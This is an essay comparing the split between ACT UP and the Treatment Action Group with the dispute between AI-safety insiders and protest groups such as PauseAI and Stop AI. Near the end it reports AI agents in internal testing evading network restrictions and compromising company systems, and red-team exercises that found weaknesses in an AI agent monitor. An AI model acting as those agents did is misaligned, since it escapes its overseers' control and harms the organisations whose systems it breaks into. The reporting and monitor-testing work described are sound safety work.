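ACT UP's most ambitious plan after the split was the Barbara McClintock Project to Cure AIDS, named after a geneticist who had died in 1992. Larry Kramer had called for something similar in his foreword to TAG's review, with emergency powers for leading experts, as in the Manhattan Project. According to ONE National Gay and Lesbian Archives, ACT UP's version would have been a presidential programme independent of the NIH.

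An ACT UP member described the project in POZ (1995). It would recruit scientists from many fields to study conventional and alternative approaches, and its researchers would give up their financial ties to drug companies. It could also take over a promising treatment that a company had shelved, much as a government can take land for a road. The estimated cost was $1.84 billion over five years, or about $370 million a year, which is two-fifths of what the President had requested for all NIH AIDS research in 1993.

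Congressman Jerrold Nadler of New York introduced the bill in October 1993, four months after Clinton signed the OAR reform. ProPublica's *H.R.3310* lists five co-sponsors. Nadler introduced a second version in May 1994, according to the *Journal of the House of Representatives* (1994), and supporters ran a newspaper advertisement that month to recruit more members of Congress. A third version in January 1995 had 25 co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *H.R.761*, but Republicans had just won control of the House. The first and third versions never got past a subcommittee.

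Supporters of ACT UP's proposal reasonably objected to researchers' ties to companies and to a grant system that discouraged unusual ideas, and TAG shared some of these complaints. But TAG asked the NIH to redistribute control among its parts, a change Kennedy could add to a bill that was already moving, while ACT UP asked Congress to create a second research agency and bar NIH officials from running it. Nobody has tested whether ACT UP's plan would have produced a cure sooner. Doctors still have no cure to offer most people with HIV, so TAG's approach has not reached that goal either.

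The same article makes a serious complaint about Peter Staley. In January 1995 the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, reportedly proposed letting ACT UP members contribute to a meeting of a federal task force on AIDS drugs. Staley, who had a seat on the task force, argued against this. The writer concluded that "it is the nature of the establishment to co-opt critics". This is an opponent's account and gives no reason for Staley's objection. If it is accurate, Staley tried to keep other activists from contributing to a task force that protest had helped him join. That is better evidence of elitism than of service to the FDA, since Kessler wanted to let them contribute.

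### Funerals and decline

By the summer of 1993 ACT UP's members were holding public funerals for their dead. The Marys, an affinity group that included many members of TAG, took the embalmed body of Tim Bailey to the Capitol in Washington. (Harrington gives the date as 1 June, and TAG's chronology gives 1 July.) On 16 July mourners gathered around the open coffin of Jon Greenberg, another member, in a park in New York. Four days later Chris DeBlasio, a founder of TAG, died.

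These funerals made no demand that an official could grant, so their effect on policy is a poor measure of what they achieved. They showed the public what the death figures meant and let people grieve together at a time when no treatment worked for long. They also show that friendships between the two groups survived the split.

ACT UP was already shrinking. Sarah Schulman told The Forward that its meetings had drawn 300 to 700 people, fewer than the 900 Staley remembered, and that its largest demonstration drew 7,000. ACT UP still exists but is a fraction of that size and holds few large protests.

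Researchers interviewed 125 current and former members of the New York group between 2013 and 2015. The sample included 102 men and 23 women, and 19 of the 125 were people of colour. Of the 118 who had left, 78 per cent had gone before 1993, after an average of just over four years. They chose their reasons from a list and could pick more than one:

| Reason for leaving | Share |
|---|---|
| Ready to move on to school, career or personal life | 42% |
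| Splintering of the organisation | 36% |
| Exhaustion | 27% |
| ACT UP had lost its purpose | 23% |
| Friends had left, moved away or died | 20% |

Men and women gave similar reasons, but the survey included only 23 women and could have missed a small or moderate difference. Half of the answers to a question about the hardest part of belonging concerned conflict.

The survey suggests that splits did real damage but were not the main reason most people left. However, the researchers found people through friends and Facebook, and they could not interview members who had died, whose loss was itself one of the main reasons for the decline. "Splintering" could also mean any of several quarrels, not only the departure of about twenty people to TAG.

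By 2000 ACT UP/San Francisco, which had lost its treatment activists a decade earlier, was denying that HIV causes AIDS. In POZ's *The Boys in the Band*, a member of ACT UP/Philadelphia called this frightening and said it put thousands of people's health at risk. The San Francisco group had drenched Fischl and another researcher in fake blood and overturned Kramer's table at a benefit where he appeared with Fauci. A chapter may become easier for denialists to take over when it loses most of the people who can read a clinical trial. But New York also lost its treatment specialists and did not turn to denialism, so their departure cannot be the whole explanation.

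### How historians judge the consequences

Schulman's *Let the Record Show* treats the split as a sign of ACT UP's declining vitality. In her Forward interview, she argued more broadly that movements need "big tent politics" because a few people cannot win alone. Her example was Karin Timour, a straight woman who joined ACT UP hoping to make friends and then ran a five-year national campaign against insurers that refused to cover people with HIV. Schulman credits her with making hundreds of thousands of people eligible for insurance, and says nobody had interviewed Timour about it before.

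The journalist David France gives the treatment activists a much larger part in *How to Survive a Plague*, his 2012 documentary and 2016 book. The film follows Staley, Harrington and a few others from the early protests to the 1996 drugs that ended the worst of the dying, so it presents the founding of TAG as a step towards those drugs. The book's subtitle credits "citizens and science" with taming AIDS.

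Schulman objected to the film's focus on "five white people", although she agreed that they "did great things". Larriva-Latt's *Conflict, On View* cites a similar criticism by the scholar Jih-Fei Cheng, that popular accounts tend to show white men overcoming the epidemic through medicine. Jose Fidelino, one of ACT UP's members of colour, had feared at the time that people would forget the crisis once there were drugs. He thought this had happened, since poor people and people of colour went on dying sooner.

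The criticism is fair as it applies to the history of ACT UP. A film about drug research will naturally feature the people who worked on it, but viewers who know only that film will not learn about the insurance campaign or the change in the AIDS definition. Schulman's ACT UP Oral History Project has a gap too. Jim Hubbard, who founded it with her, says the most common criticism of the project is its lack of diversity, which he attributes partly to many members of colour dying before anyone could record them.

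Epstein finished his history before the results of combination therapy were known, so its success in 1996 could not influence his judgment of the 1992 split. He asks "Victory or co-optation?" about the activists' seats on the ACTG and calls the choice too stark. In his view, they gained real influence and became more like the experts as they did so.

### Where the groups belong in Gamson's table

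William Gamson's table sorts protest groups by whether their opponents accepted them and whether the people they spoke for gained anything new.

TAG's outcome fits Gamson's category of full response. Officials and politicians consulted the group, and its ideas became law. Epstein (1995) notes in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* that treatment activists had become full voting members of NIH committees. People with HIV gained better-tested drugs and, from 1996, effective treatment. The classification is weaker for people who could not afford the new drugs. TAG's mission statement promised to help "all people living with HIV" get care, but these people had representation without any benefit, which is Gamson's definition of co-optation.

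The Women's Caucus belongs under pre-emption because its members won the new definition without officials ever treating them as regular partners. They came closest to acceptance with the national conference on women in December 1990, a single event that followed sit-ins and threats. The term "pre-emption" is a little misleading because it suggests that officials conceded early to avoid a fight, but they held out for four years.

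The McClintock campaign won neither acceptance nor new advantages, so it counts as a collapse. This classification applies only to that campaign, not to everything ACT UP did after 1992.

Gamson's table records what a group's supporters gained but not who caused it. People with HIV would have benefited from protease inhibitors in 1996 even if TAG had never existed, though perhaps with less knowledge of how to use them.

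### What a fair comparison would need

Simply comparing the two lists of achievements would be unfair. TAG took some of the movement's most experienced people, and with them much of ACT UP's technical knowledge, and it kept the seats that thousands of protesters had helped to win. ACT UP kept its open meetings and the arguments that came with them. TAG also benefited from the threat of protest and from protests it held jointly with ACT UP.

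If the group had stayed together after January 1992, Kennedy's aides might have adopted the NIH plan anyway, since Link, Gonsalves and Harrington could have written it as members of T+D. But they wrote it in about six months, which they might not have managed while defending themselves at ACT UP's Monday meetings. A moratorium would also have kept them away from the OAR officials who supplied the lists. On the other hand, a united ACT UP might have put more pressure on Congress over the immigration amendment, or over health insurance after 1996.

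A historian would need monthly attendance figures from before and after the split, and the dates on which members died or left, to separate the effect of the split from the effects of death and exhaustion. Other chapters could serve as a comparison if their records survive. Philadelphia is not among the chapters reported to have broken up in the early 1990s, and it was still active in 2000. If chapters that stayed together shrank as quickly as New York did, the split probably mattered less than Schulman suggests.

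## Where does a similar dispute appear in AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at almost all mental work, and some think it could escape human control and kill everyone. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are building ever more powerful systems and employ many of the people who worry about them. In May 2023 the heads of all three signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who fear the technology therefore face a choice like the one that divided ACT UP, between working with the institutions they want to change and protesting against them.

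The insiders are safety researchers at the companies, outside evaluators who need a company's permission to test its models, and policy groups that advise officials. The outsiders are protest groups, mainly PauseAI and Stop AI, and the 2025 hunger strikers. ControlAI, a campaign group set up in 2023, is hard to place. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it lobbies British lawmakers and doesn't hold demonstrations, but it is extremely critical of the established AI safety organisations and of Coefficient Giving, the foundation that is their main funder.

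Much of the reporting on this dispute comes from Transformer, a publication about AI. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Its publisher also receives money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is PauseAI's largest single donor. Transformer discloses both connections and prints criticism of both sides.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He took the idea from the Future of Life Institute's open letter that March, in which more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts asked companies to pause further development. PauseAI wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general-purpose systems. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation. Joseph Miller, who runs the British group, is also an AI safety researcher.

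PauseAI is small. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group says it has had $600,000 since 2023 and is active in more than 15 countries. One commenter asked how it would tell its volunteers that the money would last only until October.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. The group wants a permanent international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. In February 2025 police arrested three of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

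Accounts differ on whether Stop AI grew out of PauseAI. Transformer traces it to a "No AGI" hashtag on social media, but also quotes PauseAI's explanation that its leaders would not let Stop AI's founders, Reichstadter and Kirchner, carry out illegal protests. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in the Fortune report *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." Morgan (2026), who interviewed Reichstadter for the magazine UnHerd, writes that he met Kirchner through PauseAI and that they bonded over the idea of civil resistance. These accounts are compatible if the founders came from PauseAI and the hashtag brought them supporters. Stop AI is thus an offshoot of PauseAI, although PauseAI never approved of it. Its founders wanted more disruption, unlike the people who left ACT UP, who had wanted more meetings.

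PauseAI's code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey the law. Elmore says the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message so that nobody associates it with extreme views. Stop AI also requires nonviolence but regards arrest as useful. In November 2025 an investigator from San Francisco's public defender's office walked onto a stage to hand Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a subpoena for the trial of protesters who had blocked the company's doors. Stop AI boasted that, for the first time, a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the threat of extinction.

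That autumn Stop AI's new leader, Matthew Hall, wanted to talk less about extinction and more about other harms. Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in November, returned to ask for the group's money, and allegedly hit Hall when he refused. According to Hall, Kirchner said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The group expelled Kirchner, and he then disappeared. As a precaution, a member told the police that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. He was still missing in April 2026. Friends told reporters that he had been under great stress and feared that AI would harm his sister.

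### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Futurism described him as a member of Stop AI, but Morgan reports that he had left in August after internal disputes. A few days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started his own strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, which lasted about a week.

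Climate activists have used hunger strikes to pressure governments. Reichstadter and Trazzi aimed theirs at companies. Reichstadter asked Anthropic's "management, directors and employees" to stop what they were doing and repair the harm they had caused. He thus held individual safety researchers partly responsible for the company's conduct, a view many insiders would dispute.

Neither company responded, but the strikes got press coverage and seem to have shaped Trazzi's later work. He had found a short PauseAI protest frustrating and told Transformer that activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". In 2026 he organised protests under the name Stop the AI Race, which drew larger crowds than his vigil had.

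### What the outsiders say about the insiders

Outsiders accuse the companies of "safetywashing", or using safety work or language to look more responsible than they are. A summary of *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* describes the practice as performative, low-effort gestures and gives the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as an example. The term describes the companies, but the accusation also involves the insiders because the companies can point to their work.

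The argument is that a safety team may make its company's next model less dangerous, but its existence may also reassure regulators, investors and new recruits, and so help the company build the following model sooner. If the second effect is larger, the team leaves the world worse off, and a better reputation increases the damage. The argument does not require anyone on the team to be insincere. It does assume that outsiders are reassured, which is hard to measure, and that the team's methods will not work well enough to matter, which many safety researchers would deny.

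*What just happened?* makes a historical version of the co-optation charge. Researchers used to distinguish "alignment research", which tries to make AI do what people intend, from "capabilities research", which makes it more powerful. The essay argues that this distinction lost most of its meaning as a "pragmatic" style of alignment work spread, and that the work helped the three leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety". The two kinds of research do overlap, because a model that follows instructions better is safer in some ways and also easier to sell. But that does not show that the companies would have moved much more slowly without the safety researchers.

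Outsiders also object to the belief that some AI companies are better than others. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*) that the climate movement learned decades ago not to trust industry, after companies such as Exxon lied about fossil fuels. He said some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys" and others as "bad guys" when all of them are in "the same race to the bottom".

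Stop AI has made the same point far more rudely. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped onto the stage at a conference on effective altruism, a charitable movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The speaker was Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The protester called him a murderer and insulted the audience. Most people there were probably sympathetic to the cause, so the protest is unlikely to have changed many minds.

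Insiders have made some of the sharpest statements of this complaint. A survey in about 2024 asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what mistakes their community was making. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes the reply of Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. He said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders could not easily judge whether to trust the community's stated motives, because its actions often looked the same as seeking power.

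The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, has divided AI safety into people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and people who do not want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls this framing counterproductive. The framing is also hostile to the first group, many of whom would prefer that nobody raced. But it identifies the main disagreement, which is whether a careful company at the front makes the race safer or just adds another competitor.

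### Jobs, access and money

The accusation of dependence is about what insiders could lose. A company can dismiss an employee, withdraw an evaluator's access or stop inviting a policy group to meetings. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports a perception among researchers outside the companies that work is "less relevant if you don't have model access". A researcher who believes this has a reason to stay on good terms with a company even if it doesn't pay them.

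The staff's views might also shift without any threat. People who are optimistic about a company are more likely to join it and to be promoted, while pessimists tend to leave. Those who stay work with colleagues who agree with them and share a financial interest in the company's success. Management can also keep bad news from them. If these pressures are strong, a company could end up with a safety staff that sincerely considers its models safe enough, and outsiders could not tell whether that opinion came from the evidence or from selection.

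AI companies also depend on their workers. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of activism by AI workers and researchers, and attributed its successes to a shared culture and to the bargaining power workers had because companies were competing for a small number of skilled people. In one such case, Google's employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in warfare, and the company pulled out. Unlike PauseAI, Google's staff could threaten to take their labour elsewhere. That power would shrink if AI systems took over more of the research.

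*Let's have more partial insiders* points out that an AI company chooses to give its best models and its information only to employees, and could give outsiders part of the same access at some loss of security. An evaluator with a guaranteed right to test models would have much less to fear from publishing a bad result than one whose access depends on a company's goodwill, even if the company has never threatened to end that access.

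Money is the most obvious temptation. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of up to $2 trillion and raised about $81 billion. Employees who own shares presumably gained from this, and would lose from a long pause in development. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI describes a subtler dependence, on reputation. He says most policy organisations worry about seeming respectable because they act as though their difficulty were persuading people, but he thinks most lawmakers have never heard of the risk.

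ControlAI persuaded a number of British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which suggests that at least some politicians will listen to a frank account of it. But signing a statement is easy for a politician, and voting for a law that angered the industry would be a harder test.

### What the insiders reply

Transformer credits the "inside game" with results in three governments. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required companies to report on their systems. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute, which recruited researchers from the leading companies to test models, and other countries copied it. Safety advocates inside regulatory bodies also pushed for testing and transparency rules that became part of the European Union's AI Act in 2024.

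President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its law, though the British institute has lasted better. The two setbacks support the outsiders' view that policies without public support are easy to undo. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament told its activists she agreed with them but could not act without public support. But a protest movement would also have had trouble stopping a new president from cancelling his predecessor's order.

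According to Transformer, safety researchers inside the companies have won a significant share of computing power for alignment research and helped to create a culture in which staff quickly criticise companies with weak safeguards. It gives no figures for the computing power and doesn't name the companies that provided it. Computing power used for safety is the most direct evidence that staff have changed what a company does, so a critic would want to know how much there was and whether it lasted.

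Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, gives the fullest argument against building a mass movement. He thinks AI safety's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the vague support that most people already give to regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He expects that crowds would gather for demands such as halting data centre construction or protecting children online, and that the movement would stop raising the danger of extinction. He also fears that respectable organisations would become associated with "perceived crackpot protesters". But he admits that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between those who think of themselves as insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

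Minh Nguyen left climate activism for AI safety in 2021. He worries that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor understanding of the problem, citing the argument over data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks technical people underestimate the public, and that some are "very rude and dismissive" about involving them. She takes the fear of polarisation more seriously, as does de Simone, who says the movement must at all costs avoid what happened to climate change in American politics.

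Polls offer some support to both sides. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72 per cent of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62 per cent in its 2023 survey. But a 2025 poll found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First concludes from public opinion that AI safety has to join other causes. He argues that Congress will pass some law on AI and that the people who organise will decide what is in it. Leicht could reply that a coalition that cares least about extinction will probably trade away protections against it first.

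Insiders can also say that a company that slowed down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful one. Protesters often accept this. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who marched in San Francisco in November 2026, said that OpenAI would get ahead if only Anthropic slowed down, and that China would get ahead if only the United States did. He concluded that only a treaty could work. An insider who starts from the same facts may conclude that careful people should work on the most advanced systems until there is a treaty. Someone can hold both views, but a person who takes the job at the company may never find a good moment to leave.

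### Signs of movement towards the outside

Some leading insiders have moved towards public campaigning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who did much to start the field, long considered public persuasion a distraction. They have since published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices. Soares spoke at a street protest the next month.

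That February, AI safety leaders surveyed at a summit ranked advocacy, policy and governance first among priorities, according to *The bottleneck is political will, not research*. Its author runs a think tank that does this sort of work, and acknowledges that interest. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains, however, that almost no major AI safety organisation had done any coalition-building or activism, and that little more than 1,000 people had promised to join a planned march on Washington.

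### Resignations in protest

An insider who loses faith in a company can resign and say why. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to warn about the technology. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, had resigned by February 2026. In an open letter to his colleagues, he wrote, "The world is in peril." Outsiders can cite him as an insider who left. But he blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, so the letter is weak evidence that he considered Anthropic's safety work a sham.

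NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, had quit before his equity vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. Because he gave up money, it is hard to call his warning self-serving. His departure drew a public statement from Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed. A resignation may have its greatest effect by getting people who still have influence inside a company to speak openly. But it also removes one of the people most likely to object next time, and someone less worried may take the job. Staff who want to avoid this can stay and refuse particular tasks, though the company may then sideline them.

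### The protests of 2026

According to PauseAI's own history, in June 2025 it held its largest protest to that date, over what it called Google DeepMind's broken safety commitments. The commitments concerned testing and were voluntary, so the company faced no legal penalty for breaking them, and protest was one of the few ways to put pressure on it. The protests grew during 2026. In February, PauseAI and a new British group called Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of several AI companies, asking chief executives to say publicly that they supported a pause. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the organisers were delighted with the turnout.

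Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco in March, and both Elmore and Soares spoke. One demand was that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did. This is a modest request, since a company could agree and change nothing until its rivals agreed. It also answers the insiders' point about slowing down alone.

British protesters marched again in the autumn. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* connects the march with an incident that July, when AI agents in internal testing at OpenAI evaded network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later called the incident a warning about increasingly capable agents. Outsiders saw it as an example of what the companies' safety staff had failed to prevent.

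On 14 November, a few days before the American and Chinese presidents were to meet in Shenzhen, Trazzi's group marched to OpenAI's headquarters to demand a treaty against superintelligence. Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), a Greek report based on the news agency AFP, says the group had announced rallies in about 20 cities. Five days later, protesters in New York and San Francisco demonstrated over Anthropic's stock market listing. Police made several arrests in New York, according to Elbadil's Arabic report *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026).

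| Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|
| London, Google DeepMind, June 2025 | A few dozen |
| London, several companies, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak |
| San Francisco, Anthropic, March 2026 | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| London, autumn 2026 | Hundreds |
| San Francisco, OpenAI, 14 November 2026 | About 150 |
| New York, Nasdaq, 19 November 2026 | About 30 |
| San Francisco, Anthropic, 19 November 2026 | About 90 |

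These numbers are small, and they had stopped growing by the end of the year, although public anxiety about AI was widespread. Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The crowd in March was mostly male and nearly all white, and few passers-by could have understood its signs.

A different kind of coalition formed in October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a walkout on 20 October, among them the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Public Citizen, which had attacked placebo trials abroad in the 1990s. Most work mainly on other causes. Stop the AI Race took part, but PauseAI is not on the list. Protesters in San Francisco rallied outside OpenAI that day, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) says they wanted Congress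 to freeze rapid development and write more thoughtful regulations. This is the broad alliance that McCoy wants and Leicht fears, and it is too recent to know whether extinction will remain among its concerns.

By then, the line between the two camps was also less clear among protesters. Adam Kaufman, who worked for an AI safety nonprofit, joined a protest outside Anthropic against the company's listing. Sydney von Arx spoke there for a group that wanted a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself warned that this process could outrun human control.

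### Violence and the radical flank

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who allegedly also tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. He was not a member of PauseAI or Stop AI, and both condemned the attack. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, and PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. According to Stop AI, he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

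Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers, even without a call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautioned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force, and thought that ignoring such groups could increase resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that the attack made organised protest more necessary, because protest gave people "something other than violence to do".

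Sociologists would call this a question about the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's more radical groups do to its moderate ones. As an example of help, Rogers told Transformer about Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to campaign for home insulation. The public disliked it, but moderate groups working on the same issue then gained influence and won policy changes. She added that violence can make a whole movement seem tarnished. Someone acting outside any organisation attacked Altman's house, so PauseAI's strict internal rules could not have prevented it, but they gave PauseAI a credible answer when reporters called.

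### The movements that AI activists look to

AI safety writers do not seem to have drawn on ACT UP or TAG in their main public arguments about strategy. They usually draw on the climate movement instead. De Simone learned from it to distrust industry, Rogers admires its mix of tactics, and members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring Stop AI. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel recommended the climate activists' "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Trazzi was thinking of Gandhi's fasts when he went on hunger strike. *Go Mobilize* studies the European protests of the late 1990s against genetically modified crops to see whether protest could bring about a pause in AI. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a member of Social Change Lab, uses the climate and civil rights movements to explain why movements need anger, leaders, money, a triggering event and a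 political opening.

Miller's example is the closest to what the ACT UP dispute was about. He pointed to the British campaign against slavery, in which a small group lobbied members of Parliament while it built popular support. Miller took hope from how quickly the abolitionists changed public opinion. But the law against the slave trade passed in 1807, twenty years after the abolition committee was founded, and that is a long time for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

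These examples mostly help activists who want to attract more people or put pressure on governments. They are less useful to a movement whose experts work inside the institutions it opposes, the situation treatment activists faced after 1990. A case study in the University of Michigan's *HIV/AIDS treatment regulation* uses AIDS activism as a model for governing nuclear power rather than AI. It proposes that people living near advanced reactors could help oversee them, as people with HIV used their own experience to change drug policy.

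## How far does the comparison between AIDS activism and AI safety hold?

AI safety writers have mostly taken their lessons from other movements, but in the ACT UP dispute, as in AI safety, the people with the most technical knowledge worked alongside the institutions their movement wanted to change. The two cases differ most in what those people wanted and what the institutions could give them.

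### Whom the insiders speak for

Many of TAG's founders had HIV and expected to take the drugs whose trials they argued about, so a bad judgement could have killed them. They were still a narrow sample of people with HIV, and nobody had elected them.

AI safety researchers also face the danger they work on, but an AI that escaped control could kill everyone, so the danger gives them no special standing. When TAG's founders accepted the risks of an untested drug, they had a disease that would otherwise probably kill them. A researcher who accepts a small risk of catastrophe to keep a careful company in the lead accepts it for billions of people whom nobody has asked. The researcher may also own shares in the company.

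AI protesters have no better mandate than AI insiders. Their crowds are small, and the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI. Transformer quotes a report by Social Change Lab that calls most AI safety advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It also finds little cohesion between the writers who went on strike in Hollywood over AI, the towns fighting data centres and the researchers who study superintelligence. In ACT UP, the treatment activists and their critics met in the same hall every Monday. AI insiders have never had to meet regularly with people who have other worries about AI.

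### How they got in and what they want

ACT UP's activists won their seats on the ACTG's committees by protesting and by refusing a weaker offer for a year. AI insiders mostly get their positions by applying for jobs. They owe their companies confidentiality, and no movement sent them there or can ask them to report back. T+D's members answered to ACT UP, at least formally, until January 1992.

The contrast is weaker after the split, when TAG's members kept their seats without ACT UP behind them. Outside pressure has also helped some AI insiders. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he did so after researchers had left and warned of threats to human existence. Those researchers were former insiders rather than street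 protesters, and recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems must also have pushed him to make the promise.

The difference in aims is larger. TAG wanted more and better drugs, and drug companies could meet that demand profitably. Roche nearly doubled the size of one saquinavir trial after TAG complained, and was selling the drug by the end of the following year. Officials could also have granted the women's demands without refusing T+D's.

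Co-optation is a greater risk in AI than it was in AIDS research. PauseAI asks companies to stop training the systems their future revenue depends on. A company can satisfy its safety staff with computing power, and outside evaluators with desks and laptops, for a tiny fraction of what a long pause would cost. It therefore has a strong reason to deal with insiders and ignore protesters, and each deal may improve its reputation without slowing it down.

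TAG came closest to PauseAI's position in 1994, when it asked the FDA to delay approving saquinavir. Even then, it wanted 12,000 people to receive the drug during a trial.

Some AI insiders now want a slower pace too. Amodei's September essay urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR, a nonprofit evaluator that was studying Anthropic's internal data at the time, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR compared whole years, so its estimate can't show whether the essay had any effect. By that estimate, Anthropic would have to roughly halve its rate of improvement on these tasks to return to its 2025 pace.

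Unlike Anthony Fauci's institute, Anthropic also has rivals. Fauci could open a committee or change a trial's entry rules without losing anything to a competing agency, and Congress could overrule him, as it did in 1993. Burroughs Wellcome had the only licensed HIV drug when it cut the price of AZT, so the cut cost it money but no market share. An AI company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals.

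A single company can more easily make concessions that its rivals cannot exploit, such as stronger safeguards or access for evaluators. Competition limits even these concessions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's removal of evidence from METR's report by arguing that the evidence might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A real slowdown would probably need governments to bind all the companies at once, so the protesters' demand for a treaty makes more sense than it may seem. But the accord the companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and President Trump has praised their "tremendous self-policing".

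### Expertise and feedback

Both movements produced a small group who could follow the technical argument and a larger group who had to trust them. A determined newcomer to ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee (T+D) could read the published trials and, after a year or two, argue with a virologist. Government staff also gave Gregg Gonsalves and Mark Harrington a list of every outside AIDS grant.

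In AI safety, much of the evidence is secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so even a reader with METR's skills could not check its conclusions. Harrington's rule that activists must "listen to the data" is hard to apply when only a few people can see the data.

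However, AI safety is less clearly divided between experts and laypeople. The industry's public critics include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, and the safety researcher who runs PauseAI's British group. An AI company cannot easily treat them the way the ACTG's investigators treated enthusiasts for unproven remedies.

TAG also learned whether it was right. Harrington thought Roche's trial of saquinavir was unlikely to give clear evidence, but in 1996 it did. An AI safety team that prevents a catastrophe sees nothing happen, just as it would if there had never been any danger. Protesters who delayed a dangerous model would have the same problem. Either group could be mistaken for years without learning it.

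Researchers can test smaller claims. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise in 2026 in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, as a METR employee had at Anthropic that March. These results are useful in the way an early drug trial is, because a company learned of gaps in monitoring it had trusted.

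It is harder to infer real-world safety from test results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood as saying it is "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings. AIDS researchers had the same trouble with surrogate markers until they could compare T-cell counts with deaths. AI evaluators can compare their results with incidents, but not with the catastrophe they most want to prevent.

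### Do outsiders help insiders?

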